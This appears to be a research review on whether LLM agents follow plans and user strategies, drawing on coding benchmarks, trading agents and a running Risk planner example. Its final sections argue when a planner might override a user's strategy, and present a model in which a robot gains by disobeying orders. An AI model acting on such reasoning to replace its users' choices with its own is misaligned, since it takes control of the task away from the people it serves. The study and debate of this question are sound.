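Adding the summary barely changed compliance for any model except DeepSeek-R1, so the first row is a good guide to how the other models handle the standard plan. Devstral-small nearly always completes the four phases in order, but it also runs the existing tests. DeepSeek-V3 almost never does anything outside the plan's phases, but it often skips some of them. GPT-5 mini tends to skip reproduction when a bug is easy and follows the plan more closely when it is hard. DeepSeek-R1 complies less than any of the other models.

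Under the standard plan, successful runs had significantly higher compliance than failed runs for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear relationship between compliance and success. For GPT-5 mini, failed runs were slightly more compliant. This may be chance, but it would be consistent with GPT-5 mini following the plan most closely on the bugs it is least likely to fix.

All four models fixed fewer bugs when the plan was removed, which is better evidence that the plan helps. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small and largest for DeepSeek-R1, which had followed the plan least. A plan can apparently improve an agent's work even when the agent doesn't follow it closely.

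### Habits from training

Without a plan, Devstral-small still mostly went through the same four phases. GPT-5 mini did too, though it often skipped the reproduction phase, while the DeepSeek models tended to navigate, patch and stop. Liu and colleagues attribute these habits to training, which may have included the standard workflow or even solutions to the test problems.

When the plan put patching before reproduction, DeepSeek-V3 often patched straight after navigating, as instructed, which suited its tendency to skip reproduction. The new order conflicted with Devstral-small's habit of reproducing the bug first, and it kept doing so. Its order compliance averaged 0.75 in successful runs, exactly the score a run gets if it includes all the phases but keeps the old order. It seems to have ignored the change in most of these runs, yet its overall compliance was still 0.84.

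The score gives every phase of a strategy the same weight, but a user may care about only one of them. Suppose a Risk user wants White to defend Purple, beat Black, attack Grey and enter Red, in that order. A planner that attacks Grey before Black but otherwise follows the strategy gets 0.91. If beating Black first was the whole point of the strategy, the user would call that a failure.

### When a bad plan is worse than none

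Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. GPT-5 mini lost little performance with no plan but did much worse with a plan that omitted only validation. With no plan, the agent can follow its own habits, which include checking its work. An incomplete plan seems to suppress some of these habits. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, for example, reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that omitted reproduction.

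The evidence from DeepSeek-R1 is harder to interpret. When the plan left out the reproduction phase, the model wrote its commands in an invalid format in 349 of the 497 problems, and these runs eventually stopped. But the same failure occurred in 413 problems when the plan only added a summary, so the model seems to have been sensitive to any change in its instructions, whether or not the plan was bad.

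An agent can also follow a plan more closely but succeed less often. GPT-5 mini tends to skip the reproduction phase, so when the plan left that phase out, the model's compliance rose from about 0.75 to 0.88, but it fixed noticeably fewer bugs.

Even the standard plan sometimes kept agents from fixing bugs. Without a plan, each model fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it hadn't fixed with one. Most of these differences were due to chance, but 31 remained across the four models after the researchers kept only problems with consistent results. In these cases, the agent following the plan had typically written an incorrect test and then kept trying to make its code pass. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch.

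### A harder benchmark and newer models

Compliance was 13% lower on average on SWE-bench Pro. The agents often alternated between navigating and patching without ever reaching validation. This result rests on only 31 of the 266 problems considered, because the researchers kept only those that at least one model could solve with the standard plan. The drop is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

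Much stronger models have appeared since these four, so the scores of these four are weak evidence of how well current agents follow plans. More training on coding tasks could make the stronger models better at following a plan, but it could also strengthen their tendency to work in a particular way.

### Plans that agents write themselves

An agent that ignores its designers' plan might still follow its own. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three newer models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. The tasks came from four benchmarks: ALFWorld (household tasks), Mind2Web and WebArena (website tasks), and SWE-bench Verified.

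Before acting, the model chose one of four kinds of plan:

- A *predefined* plan is a fixed list of steps.
- A *sequential* plan allows the model to revise the remaining steps after each one.
- A *hierarchical* plan divides the task into smaller goals.
- A *search* plan consists of several alternative plans, and a judge picks the best result.

In one condition, the model received its plan as text and then worked in the usual loop, where nothing forced it to follow the plan. In another, a program ran the kind of plan the model had chosen, for instance by giving the model one step at a time. In a third, the model had no plan.

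A rule-based checker decided whether each unenforced run kept the structure of its plan. Every step that the checker could match to an action had to appear in the declared order, but extra actions in between were allowed. These are the percentages of runs that passed:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
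| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

In ALFWorld, 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps passed, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven. Part of this decline is expected, because one missed step fails the whole plan. If each step had an independent 80% chance of passing, about 37% of the shorter plans and 23% of the longer ones would pass. DeepSeek-V4's results (37% and 21%) are close to this, so its longer plans may fail more often only because they have more steps. The pass rates for Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 fell more than a constant error rate per step would predict.

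The percentages are also rough. Two people who judged the same 100 ALFWorld runs agreed on 71, which is weak agreement after allowing for chance (a kappa of 0.35, where 1 is perfect). The checker agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. Some departures from the plan may also have been sensible, such as not opening the fridge to look for a tomato after seeing it on the counter.

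### Scoring the plan and its execution

Oota and colleagues also had the plans graded from 0 to 3 by a different language model from the one that wrote them. For *plan quality*, the judge's input includes the goal, the available tools and the plan, but not what happened afterwards. A 3 means the plan is feasible, efficient and well ordered, and a 0 means it can't work or doesn't address the goal.

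The judge scores *plan adherence* on a separate scale from 0 to 3. It breaks the plan into steps and looks for evidence in the run that the agent completed each one. A 3 means the agent completed nearly all the important steps, a 2 most of them, and a 1 only a few. A 0 means the run doesn't meaningfully follow the plan. Task success doesn't affect the score, so an agent can get a 3 for faithfully carrying out a bad plan. If the agent openly revises its plan, the judge uses the revised version.

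In ALFWorld, plan quality had almost no correlation with success, never exceeding 0.18. Qwen3.6 had its highest success rate, 79%, with search plans, even though these received the lowest average grade of its plans, 1.94. A plan that looks good can still suit the situation badly, and several mediocre alternatives may work better than one careful plan.

The success rates for DeepSeek-V4 show how much enforcement helped:

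| Benchmark | No plan | Plan as text | Model's chosen kind, enforced | Best single kind, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 72.1% | 91.8% |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% |
| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 58.0% |

The paper's headline gain in ALFWorld, from 48% to 92%, compares a plan given as text with search, the best kind of enforced plan. Search tries about three plans and restarts the task for each, but a player in the middle of a Risk game can't restart. The more relevant comparison uses the kind of plan the model chose for itself. Enforcing that kind of plan helped a great deal in ALFWorld, a little in SWE-bench and Mind2Web, and not at all in WebArena.

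Enforcing a plan's structure doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes the plan. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 completed about 30% of the steps in its predefined plans within the limit of 24 actions and finished the whole plan in only 1% of tasks.

### Reminders, directives and gates

The easiest remedy is to repeat the plan. In Liu and colleagues' study, all four models fixed more bugs when the plan was repeated every five steps. But compliance clearly improved only for DeepSeek-V3, so the reminders may have helped the others mainly by bringing them back to the task after they strayed from it.

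Their data also give little support to the idea that agents forget the plan as a run gets longer. Longer and more complex runs had, if anything, slightly higher compliance. Devstral-small had by far the longest runs and followed the order of the standard plan best. These results don't rule out forgetting, because a run that skips phases is also likely to be short.

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, compared reminders with stronger measures. In their test, a user gives an agent a project plan, such as buying equipment, and then asks for steps out of order, cancels some and mentions others again. The agent must do each step only when the user asks and the earlier steps it depends on are complete, and must not repeat a step without a clear request. With Qwen3-235B and no reasoning before each reply, the share of projects without any error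 was:

- 38% when the agent had only the conversation so far
- 55% when it also saw an accurate checklist every turn
- 84% when a program told it every turn what the checklist implied, for example that a step was already done
- 98% when the program also blocked actions that broke the plan

In one case, the agent noted that the checklist marked a step as done and then repeated the step, so forgetting can't explain the error. When the model reasoned before each reply, the gaps narrowed, and blocking was no longer significantly better than telling.

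A gate can stop an action but can't make the agent take one. In Risk, for example, it could keep White out of Red but couldn't make White defend Purple. A gate also depends on a correct reading of the situation. On a benchmark where the agent must recognise from free text that a task is due, a smaller model did worse with enforcement than with the conversation alone.

Training could make some reminders unnecessary. *OPRD* (2026) trains a coding agent to imitate a teacher model that is given reminders the agent doesn't get. Some reminders state rules for the whole task, such as which files the agent may change, and others apply only to the next action. The same split would suit Risk, where "stay out of Red" applies throughout the game and "Grey has just reinforced Green" matters for one turn.

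### From procedures to strategies

Unlike a user's strategy, the coding plan is a procedure that SWE-agent's designers supply. It is the same for every user, and its purpose is to fix more bugs, so the user loses nothing if the agent departs from it for a better order of work. A Risk user, however, may want to beat Black first even if attacking Grey would win more often.

The standard plan is therefore an easy test of adherence, since following it usually helps the agent succeed and matches what it learned in training, while following a user's strategy may do neither. Habits from training act much like a generic objective because they are the same for every user, favour what has worked across many tasks, and can override an instruction. They may even be harder to correct than a generic objective, because a designer can add a penalty to a score but can't easily find the part of a model that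 makes it write a test first.

Safder, Gull and colleagues (2026), in *FinPersona-Bench*, come closer to testing strategies. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, an investment style to follow for 200 simulated trading days. In a market with no clear trend, models given the cautious style were supposed to hold only cash, and those given the aggressive style 20% cash. Repeating the instructions every day brought 17 of the 18 models closer to the cautious target but moved 16 of them further from the aggressive one.

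The second result may be due more to the target than to the models. The aggressive reminder tells the agent to buy when the trend is up, sell when it breaks and "CHASE THE BIG WINS", but doesn't mention the 20% cash target. An agent that obeys it by selling decisively could end up with more than 20% cash and a worse score.

Safder and colleagues attribute the drift to market information that builds up and weakens the instructions. But they describe the agent without reminders as stateless, meaning it sees only its instructions and the current day's data, so no history builds up to distract it. In a market crash, the gap between agents with and without reminders grew 4.4 times from the first quarter of the simulation to the last. The measure is the largest loss so far, which can never shrink, so early trading losses alone could produce this pattern. The study shows that repeating a strategy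 changes behaviour, but it is weak evidence that agents forget one.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers agents on two trading platforms built by the researchers' own lab. Users wrote their own strategies and also set sliders for preferences such as how often to trade. On one platform, the sliders overrode the text: agents on the lowest trading setting traded somewhat more if the user insisted on it in writing, but stayed within a low range. On the other, the text often overrode the slider, and agents closely followed any specific level of leverage (trading with borrowed money) that a user named. Agents on this second platform were also 1.75 times as likely to pick the third-ranked asset on a list as the fourth, because the platform displayed only the top three. An agent's behavior thus depends on the system's design and the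 model's habits as well as the user's strategy. The study doesn't measure whether agents followed their strategies less closely over time.

Newer models are good at keeping to a simple goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximise profit while messages urged them to reduce emissions instead. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal almost perfectly. But when newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the stock-trading tests. If models drift from strategies in the same way, one early attack on Red could make later ones more likely, because the model would treat its own history as an example to follow.

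The wording of a strategy may also affect whether a planner follows it. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found that models rarely broke a constant ban, such as one on certain words, but often missed an instruction for later, such as ending with an exact phrase. The tests covered single responses rather than long tasks. Still, "stay out of Red" is relevant to every attack, while "turn on Grey once Black is beaten" has to be recalled at one moment, perhaps 20 turns after the user wrote it.

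Training an agent to follow strategies doesn't necessarily make it keep to a given plan. *StraTA* (2026) trains an agent to write its own strategy and act on it, and penalizes actions that neither follow the strategy nor advance the task. This penalty wouldn't apply to an attack through Red that brings White closer to winning, even if the strategy was to stay out of Red.

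## What happens when a strategy is vague, too strict or contradictory?

A planner can follow its instructions exactly and still produce the wrong plan if the instructions are vague, stricter than the user meant, or impossible to satisfy together. Alrashedy and colleagues sort their planner's failures in Risk into three types and print two examples of each:

- The extracted constraint names the wrong territory.
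- The constraint is too restrictive and removes good moves.
- The user's description is vague, so the language model extracts too few constraints.

In one case where the planner chose the wrong territories, the user wanted to drive an opponent off Purple_E and then move on to Red_B. The user put all 14 troops on other Purple territories, ready to attack. The planner put six troops in Purple, three in Green and five on Red_B, treating Red_B as a starting point instead of a later destination.

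### All 14 troops on Yellow_D

The clearest example of an overly strict constraint comes from a user who described Yellow as a gateway to every other country and said that Red would come last:

| Territory | User | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow_D | 3 | 14 |
| Green_B | 3 | 0 |
| Blue_B | 3 | 0 |
| Purple_B | 3 | 0 |
| Blue_D | 2 | 0 |

If the language model turned this description into "Place 14 troops on Yellow_D", the filter removed every other opening, including the user's own.

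But it's hard to blame the language model here. The user wrote about starting in Yellow and never mentioned placing troops in Green, Blue or Purple, so a careful human reader might also have put everything in Yellow. In the other example of this type, the user called Red the central part of the map and the place to go, but put only two of 14 troops there and spread the rest over six other territories. The planner put all 14 in Red.

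In four of the six printed failures, the planner's placement arguably fits the written strategy at least as well as the user's. The three types therefore overlap more than their names suggest. For example, a constraint can look too strict only because the user left out the part of the strategy that would have loosened it.

### When no plan meets every constraint

A strategy can also be clear but impossible to follow. The fallback in Constraints-of-Thought's tree search helps when no proposed action meets the active constraint, but it doesn't resolve contradictions between constraints.

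*Planning with Conflicting Advice* (Myers, 2000) describes two ways for a planner to handle contradictory advice. With *soft enforcement*, the planner prefers choices that fit the user's advice but disregards any advice that causes a conflict. This is fast, but the plan may follow less of the advice than it could have. *Local maxima search* looks for sets of advice that the planner can satisfy together. It enforces each set strictly and finds better sets the longer it runs.

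The two methods can give different plans. Take the earlier invented position in which the only empty territories are those in Red and Blue, plus Green_B. White has 14 troops, and the user gives three constraints:

1. Have troops on at least three continents.
2. Put at least seven troops on every country you occupy.
3. Have no troops on Blue.

The first constraint conflicts with both of the others. Three continents with seven troops each would take 21 troops, and without Blue, only two continents have any room. The second and third constraints are compatible.

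Suppose a planner with soft enforcement starts by choosing a territory on each of three continents. It then has to disregard the other two constraints. It might place five troops on Red_A, five on Blue_B and four on Green_B, which satisfies one constraint out of three.

Local maxima search might begin the same way. It can't add either of the other constraints to the first, so the first constraint alone is a *local maximum*, a set that no single addition improves. Given more time, the search tries another starting point, such as the seven-troop rule, to which it can add the ban on Blue. It can then put seven troops on Red_A and seven on Red_B, which satisfies two constraints.

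Soft enforcement has also been useful where a planner has little time. *Integration of Advice in an Action-Selection Architecture* (Carpenter et al., 2002) reports that the ChaMeleons-2001 robot soccer team used a very similar technique to handle conflicting advice. Speed matters less in the opening placement of Risk. Users could give at most eight constraints, so a solver can easily check all 256 possible combinations.

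In the example, Alrashedy and colleagues' solver-based system would also keep the second and third constraints, because it looks for the largest set that has a solution. Its placements matched the users' own with 62.8% accuracy and the F1 score of 57.0% given earlier. The researchers don't report how often the solver had to drop a constraint, so these scores don't show whether keeping the largest set is a good rule.

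The rule's weakness is that it counts every constraint equally. If the strategy's only purpose was to spread over three continents, the user would prefer the plan that satisfies only that constraint. The rule also can't choose between two conflicting constraints when the planner could satisfy either one, because both options satisfy the same number of constraints. A planner can do better only if the user has said which constraints matter most.

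### Conflicts that appear during play

Some contradictions aren't visible when the user writes the strategy. Myers and Morley (2002), in *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance*, distinguish several kinds of conflict among instructions to software agents. A *direct* conflict, in which two instructions recommend incompatible responses to the same situation, is easy for a program to detect. An *indirect* conflict arises when each instruction seems fine but the resulting plans later interfere, for example by competing for the same resource. These conflicts are much harder to predict. In Risk, "attack Black every turn" and "keep seven troops on Purple_E" might be compatible for three turns and then conflict once White has too few troops left to do both.

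In a *situated* conflict, the agent's current circumstances prevent it from doing what the user wants. Myers and Morley give an example from a simulated disaster-relief team of trucks and helicopters. The supervisor tells the agents to respond to any medical emergency that affects more than five people. When one occurs, every vehicle is busy, so the only available option is to ignore it. An agent that uses the instruction to filter its options would reject that one too and have none left.

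Dropping the instruction would let the agent ignore the emergency, which the supervisor clearly did not intend. Myers and Morley's system can therefore also remove the conflict's source by changing what an agent is already doing, for instance to free a vehicle. A Risk planner could do something similar during the freemove phase. If the user wants Purple defended and White's spare troops are in Green, the planner could move them through a connected territory before deciding that the defence is impossible.

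### Explaining why a strategy is impossible

When the planner drops a constraint, the user may want to know why. Listing every plan that fails would be accurate but not much help. In *Why Couldn't You do that?*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019) developed a method that identifies the first necessary step the planner can't reach. In their opening example, a user wants one taxi for herself and three friends, and the service replies that this is impossible. A useful explanation is that the taxi would have to carry three passengers at some point, and new city rules allow only two.

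The method assumes that the user has a simplified picture of the problem in which a plan exists, and works in three stages:

1. It adds missing facts to the simplified picture until no plan works.
2. It returns to a simpler version that still has a solution, and finds the subgoals that every plan there must reach, in order.
3. It looks for the first of these subgoals that is unreachable once the missing facts are included.

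Such an explanation would help the user who wanted to take Purple_E and then Red_B. Suppose this user wants to go directly from Purple to Red. The link between the two territories runs only from Red_B to Purple_E. If every link ran both ways, any direct plan would have to take Purple_E first and then Red_B. On the real map, White can reach the first of these subgoals but not the second, so the planner could reply, "You can't attack Red_B from Purple_E, because that link is one-way." The user could then drop the requirement for a direct route and go through Green.

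Sreedharan and colleagues tested which explanations people prefer. Participants read a dialogue in which one person asks for a change to a delivery plan and the other has to explain why the change won't work. In the first test, 37 of 39 people preferred a short explanation to a list of three failed plans. In the second, about 75% of 60 people chose an explanation that included the unreachable subgoal over one that only showed a failed plan. That is only slightly above the 67% expected from random choices, since two of the three options included the subgoal. The study didn't test whether the explanations helped people understand the problem better.

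Computing the explanations took less than a second on average in a simple elevator domain and about six minutes in a planetary rover domain. The method is designed for classical planning, where the result of every action is known in advance, so it would need changes to handle the dice rolls in Risk.

Users may also want to know how to fix the conflict. Rebecca Eifler's thesis on explaining planning conflicts bases explanations on the smallest relaxation of the constraints that removes the conflict. In the three-constraint example, White could occupy three continents if the user dropped the ban on Blue and lowered the minimum from seven troops per country to four. Eifler found that people with access to explanations of conflicts were better at identifying trade-offs than people without them.

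### Marking constraints as hard or soft

A planner can avoid some of this guesswork if users say in advance which constraints are strict. *VeriPlan* (2025) describes a planning system in which users filled in rule templates and used a slider to set a number for how strictly the system should enforce each rule. The sliders were among the features that improved users' ratings of the system, but users had trouble choosing exact values and understanding what those values did. To understand what a strictness of 60 means for "stay out of Red", a user would need to know how the system weighs that number against everything else in the plan. Designers face the same problem when choosing a penalty.

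The successor system, *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), replaces the slider with two categories, hard and soft. Users write each constraint in their own words and mark it as one or the other, and the system handles the two types differently.

A small language model translates each hard constraint into linear temporal logic. The system then translates the result back into English so the user can delete it and try again if it's wrong. GPT-4 writes three candidate plans and converts each into the input language of PRISM. PRISM is a *model checker*, a program that explores every way a modelled system can behave and reports whether a rule is ever broken. For soft constraints, GPT-4 rates each plan from one to five stars and explains the rating.

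The user sees all three plans, starting with the one that breaks the fewest hard constraints. The system checks every hard constraint, but the plans it shows may still break some. Sorting by the number of violations has the same weakness as the Risk solver, because it ranks a plan that breaks one vital rule above a plan that breaks two minor ones. The system feeds the violations back into the next attempt, and the user can change the constraints between attempts.

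### What 83% accuracy means

Lee and colleagues report 83.12% accuracy for the translation into temporal logic. This number is the average textual similarity between the system's translations and reference translations, not the share of rules that were logically correct. They had one researcher write reference translations of 36 rules from study participants, then counted the characters they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn each of the system's translations into its reference.

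A small difference in text can reverse the meaning. "Never have troops on Red" could be `G !white_in_red`. Without the exclamation mark, which means "not", the formula requires White to be in Red at all times, but the two strings are still 93% similar. The measure can also be too harsh. In one case, the system wrote `pack_long_sleeve_shirts_for_air_conditioned_spaces` instead of `pack_long_sleeve_shirts`. A person would see that these mean the same thing, but the names are only 46% similar. (The difference could still cause trouble if the model checker doesn't recognise the longer name.)

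With 21 errors in 36 rules, the share of completely correct translations may be well below the 83% average. Seventeen of the errors were in the names of facts and four were missing logical symbols. None were in the time operators. One participant wanted the cook to get a snack while cooking, but the translation required only that the cook get a snack at some point, so a plan with a snack after dinner would pass.

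Converting plans into PRISM's language scored 97.4% on the same kind of measure, based on three plans with 55 steps in total. Accuracy matters in both conversions because a model checker can only prove that the translated plan obeys the translated rule.

### Everyday users and experts

Lee and colleagues first tested U-Define with 12 people, who each planned a family holiday, a wedding or a dinner party. Everyone used four versions of the system in random order: one with both types of constraint, one with only soft constraints, one with only hard constraints, and one with neither. These are the results for the full system compared with each of the others:

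| Compared with | Ratings of the full system | Rounds of fixing constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Neither type | Better performance (p = 0.004), usefulness (p < 0.001) and satisfaction (p = 0.005) | Fewer (p < 0.001) |
| Hard only | More useful (p = 0.007) and satisfying (p = 0.04) | More (p < 0.001) |
| Soft only | No significant difference | Fewer (p = 0.02) |

The comparison with soft constraints alone is the most direct test of what the model checker adds. The checker reduced the number of corrections, but participants didn't rate the system significantly higher when it was included. With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

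The low number of corrections in the hard-only version isn't necessarily a good sign either. Each check took about three minutes, so a 15-minute session allowed five at most. Eight participants said they spent a long time preparing a first version and then changed little.

Participants were also less forgiving of mistakes with hard constraints. Six became more frustrated when the system misread a hard constraint or missed a violation, and one called a single missed constraint a "deal breaker". The star ratings were also a problem because a plan could get five stars for its soft constraints while breaking hard ones. Five participants said the explanations for soft constraints had little effect on which plan they chose.

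In the second study, six professionals used the system for tasks from their own work, such as scheduling a construction project or allocating a grant budget. They mostly used hard constraints and often left the soft ones blank. Many of their rules, including a $3,500 budget and permits that take a month to arrive, didn't fit the system's temporal logic. The checker failed more often than it had with everyday users, and the professionals rated the system's performance lower.

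All six experts struggled to enter the many rules their tasks required, partly because they followed some rules without thinking, so four of them simplified their tasks. The experts also found that the system lacked basic knowledge of their fields. It took "one year" to mean 12 months when an academic programme manager meant a nine-month academic year, and it allowed a week for installing a toilet, which usually takes a day. Marking a constraint as hard doesn't help if the user forgets to write it down or the system misunderstands one of its words.

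### When should a planner ask?

A planner that can't tell what the user wants can ask. For the user who called Yellow a gateway, it could have asked, "Do you want all your troops in Yellow, or should I spread them out?" The answer would have ruled out most of the bad placements.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, measured how much such questions help agents with long tasks. They took tasks that agents could already do, removed details from the instructions, and produced 285 incomplete versions. In some runs, the agent could ask a simulated user, a language model that knew the missing details and answered only questions about them. The table gives the percentage of tool-use tasks that each agent completed in at least one of three attempts:

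| Model | Full instructions | One detail missing | One missing, can ask | Two missing | Two missing, can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 60.5 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 80.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 40.3 | 77.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 50.0 | 71.1 | 43.5 | 72.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 44.7 | 76.3 | 35.5 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 52.6 | 63.2 | 38.7 | 66.1 |

Asking helped every model, but none got back to its original score. The perfect scores in the first column are partly due to the researchers keeping only tasks that three of the models could complete. Requiring only one success in three attempts is also generous, because an agent can guess differently each time, while a Risk player gets only one opening placement.

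Vague wording was sometimes worse than a missing detail. When the researchers replaced a specific file name with "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption, whereas they could detect that something was missing when the detail was absent altogether. The Yellow strategy has the same problem because it seems to specify where to put the troops, which gives the planner little sign that anything is missing.

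### Asking too much

Pu and colleagues also list three drawbacks of asking the user questions: the interruption, the delay while the agent waits, and the loss of trust when an agent asks too often. They found that GPT-5.2 asked too many questions and the Gemini models too few. They think an ideal agent would ask whenever the expected value of the answer outweighs these drawbacks, but they leave the full calculation to later work.

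Suppose the planner assigns a 60% probability to the Yellow user wanting all the troops in Yellow and 40% to the user wanting them spread out. The right placement is worth 1 to the user and the wrong one 0.2. If the planner guesses, it should choose Yellow, for an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it asks and gets a clear answer, the value is 1, so it should ask if the burden on the user is less than 0.32. If the probability of Yellow were 95%, asking would add only 0.04.

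The calculation depends on the planner knowing how unsure it is, and language models are often bad at this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models prompted to ask for clarification either did so on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They therefore trained a model with two rewards. One depends on whether it asks when a request is ambiguous and answers when it isn't. The other measures how much the user's reply helps:

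$$\text{gain} = \log P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{with the reply}) - \log P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{without it})$$

If a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the reply leaves the probability unchanged, the gain is zero. Asking "Can you tell me more about your strategy?" might therefore produce a smaller gain than asking whether to spread the troops. The training needs a known correct answer for each request, but a Risk strategy usually allows several correct answers.

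*CLEAT* (2026) trains agents for a similar purpose. Its agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and it judged correctly whether a question was needed in 83.95% of all cases, including those where the instructions were complete. The first measure is not enough on its own, because an agent that always asked would score 100% on it. If half the instructions were vague, that agent would score only 50% on the second measure.

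Asking the user more questions doesn't always lead to better work, either. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), agents questioned a simulated user before starting on software tasks. As they asked more questions, the burden on the user increased, but performance often levelled off or fell. Some replies contained information that was irrelevant or that the agent couldn't use, which offset the benefit of the useful ones.

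A planner can also state its assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of how research agents handle incomplete requests, distinguishes agents that do this from those that ask a question and those that don't notice the ambiguity. For the Yellow user, the planner could propose its placement with the note "I assumed you wanted all your troops in Yellow." The user can correct this in a few words or ignore it if it's right. This works well in the opening placement, where the user can reject the plan before play begins, but not in the attack phase, where the planner can't undo a lost battle.

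Asking users for missing details may be harder in practice than it is with simulated users, who already know those details. A real Risk player may not have decided whether to spread out from Yellow until the planner asks. The question is still useful, but the player is then making a new decision, which may depend on the options the planner mentions.

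## When should a planner depart from the strategy?

A strategy can be clear, consistent and possible to follow, and still be worse than another. In the earlier Risk example, plan B defends Purple as the user asked and wins with probability 0.55, while plan A goes through Red and wins with probability 0.62. A planner that has read the strategy correctly must still choose between playing B, playing A, and consulting the user first.

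### Reasons to follow it

How to pursue a goal is largely the user's own business. Someone who plays Risk for fun may enjoy a patient defence more than seven extra wins in a hundred games, and no estimate of the odds can prove this person wrong. (It could if the user avoids Red only in the belief that Red loses games.)

The user may also know something that the objective leaves out. The planner's 0.62 comes from games against simulated opponents. If Grey is a friend who always takes revenge on whoever breaks up a continent, Plan A's real chance might be 0.45, and the user would be right to stay out of Red even without being able to estimate that chance.

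People also plan around what they expect the planner to do, so a partner who sometimes finds a better move can be harder to play with than one who always makes the expected move. If the user expects White's troops to stay in Purple and sends the next reinforcements to Green, a planner that moves the Purple troops towards Red can leave both continents exposed. In Hu and Sadigh's Hanabi study, people scored far higher with an agent whose convention they knew.

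### Reasons to depart from it

Following a bad strategy can badly hurt performance. The MicroRTS policy lost every replayed game when told to build heavy units, and some coding agents fixed certain bugs only when they worked without their plan. A user who wants to win but has chosen a bad strategy gains nothing from a planner that follows it precisely.

The situation may also have changed. If Grey moves nearly all its troops out of Red, the user in the opening example no longer has the original reason to avoid Red "for now".

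A strategy can also defeat its own purpose. On this map, "defend Purple" and "stay out of Red" work against each other. Red_B can attack Purple_E, but White can't attack back along that link and can enter Red only through Green_D. If White obeys the ban all game, Grey can collect Red's bonus every turn and use it for attacks, and White can never capture the territory they come from.

When Red is almost empty, or the ban on entering it puts Purple in danger, entering Red violates the user's literal instruction but probably serves their intent. If nothing has changed and plan A just wins more often, entering Red replaces the user's intent with the planner's objective. It is harder to decide what to do when the strategy rests on a mistaken belief, because the user would presumably change it if they had better information but hasn't done so yet.

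### A model of obedience

The idea that software should act on what people mean rather than what they type goes back at least to 1970, when "Do What I Mean" packages corrected programmers' errors. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) worked out mathematically when doing so is a good idea.

In their model, a person supervises a robot, which can be any autonomous system. At each step the person gives an order, and the robot decides whether to carry it out. Both want the same thing, namely a high reward by the *person's* standards, but only the person knows what those standards are. The reward for an action $a$ in state $s$ is a weighted sum of its features:

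$$R(s,a) = \theta^T \phi(s,a)$$

The features $\phi$ might be the number of battles or the strength of White's hold on Purple. The weights $\theta$ measure how much the person cares about each feature, and the robot has to infer them from the orders.

The person sometimes gives the wrong order. Better orders are more likely than worse ones, in proportion to

$$\exp\big(Q(s,a;\theta)/\beta\big)$$

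where $Q$ is the value of the ordered action to the person. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the person almost always gives the best order, and when it is very large, the orders are close to random.

Milli and colleagues then compare two quantities. *Obedience* is the probability that the robot follows an order. The *autonomy advantage* is the extra reward the robot earns, on average, compared with following it:

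$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,\text{robot's action}) - R(s,\text{order})\big]$$

A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero. A robot that weighs all the evidence correctly does at least as well on average, because it can always choose to obey. Milli and colleagues prove that this ideal robot obeys every order only if the person never errs. If the person does err, the robot gains by sometimes disobeying, and in the long run it follows an order only when the order is the best one. Its advantage therefore measures how much the person would lose if it always obeyed.

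### The model in numbers

Suppose a user playing Risk chooses each turn between attacking Black and defending Purple. One of these is always right for this user, but the planner doesn't know which. The right choice is worth 1 to the user and the wrong one 0. With $\beta = 1$, the user orders the right choice 73% of the time.

An obedient planner therefore earns 0.73 per turn on average. Another planner assumes that whichever order the user has given more often is the right one, and follows the latest order if there's a tie. On the first two turns it always ends up obeying. On the third it disobeys if the new order contradicts two matching earlier ones, and its average rises to 0.82. The table adds a less reliable user, with $\beta = 2$:

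| Share of right orders | Value of obeying | Value of inferring, turn 3 | Value of inferring, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 62% | 0.62 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

The planner eventually gains more from the less reliable user (0.38 against 0.27). By turn 3, however, it has gained less (0.06 against 0.09), because that user's orders are poorer evidence. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten actions and ten features.

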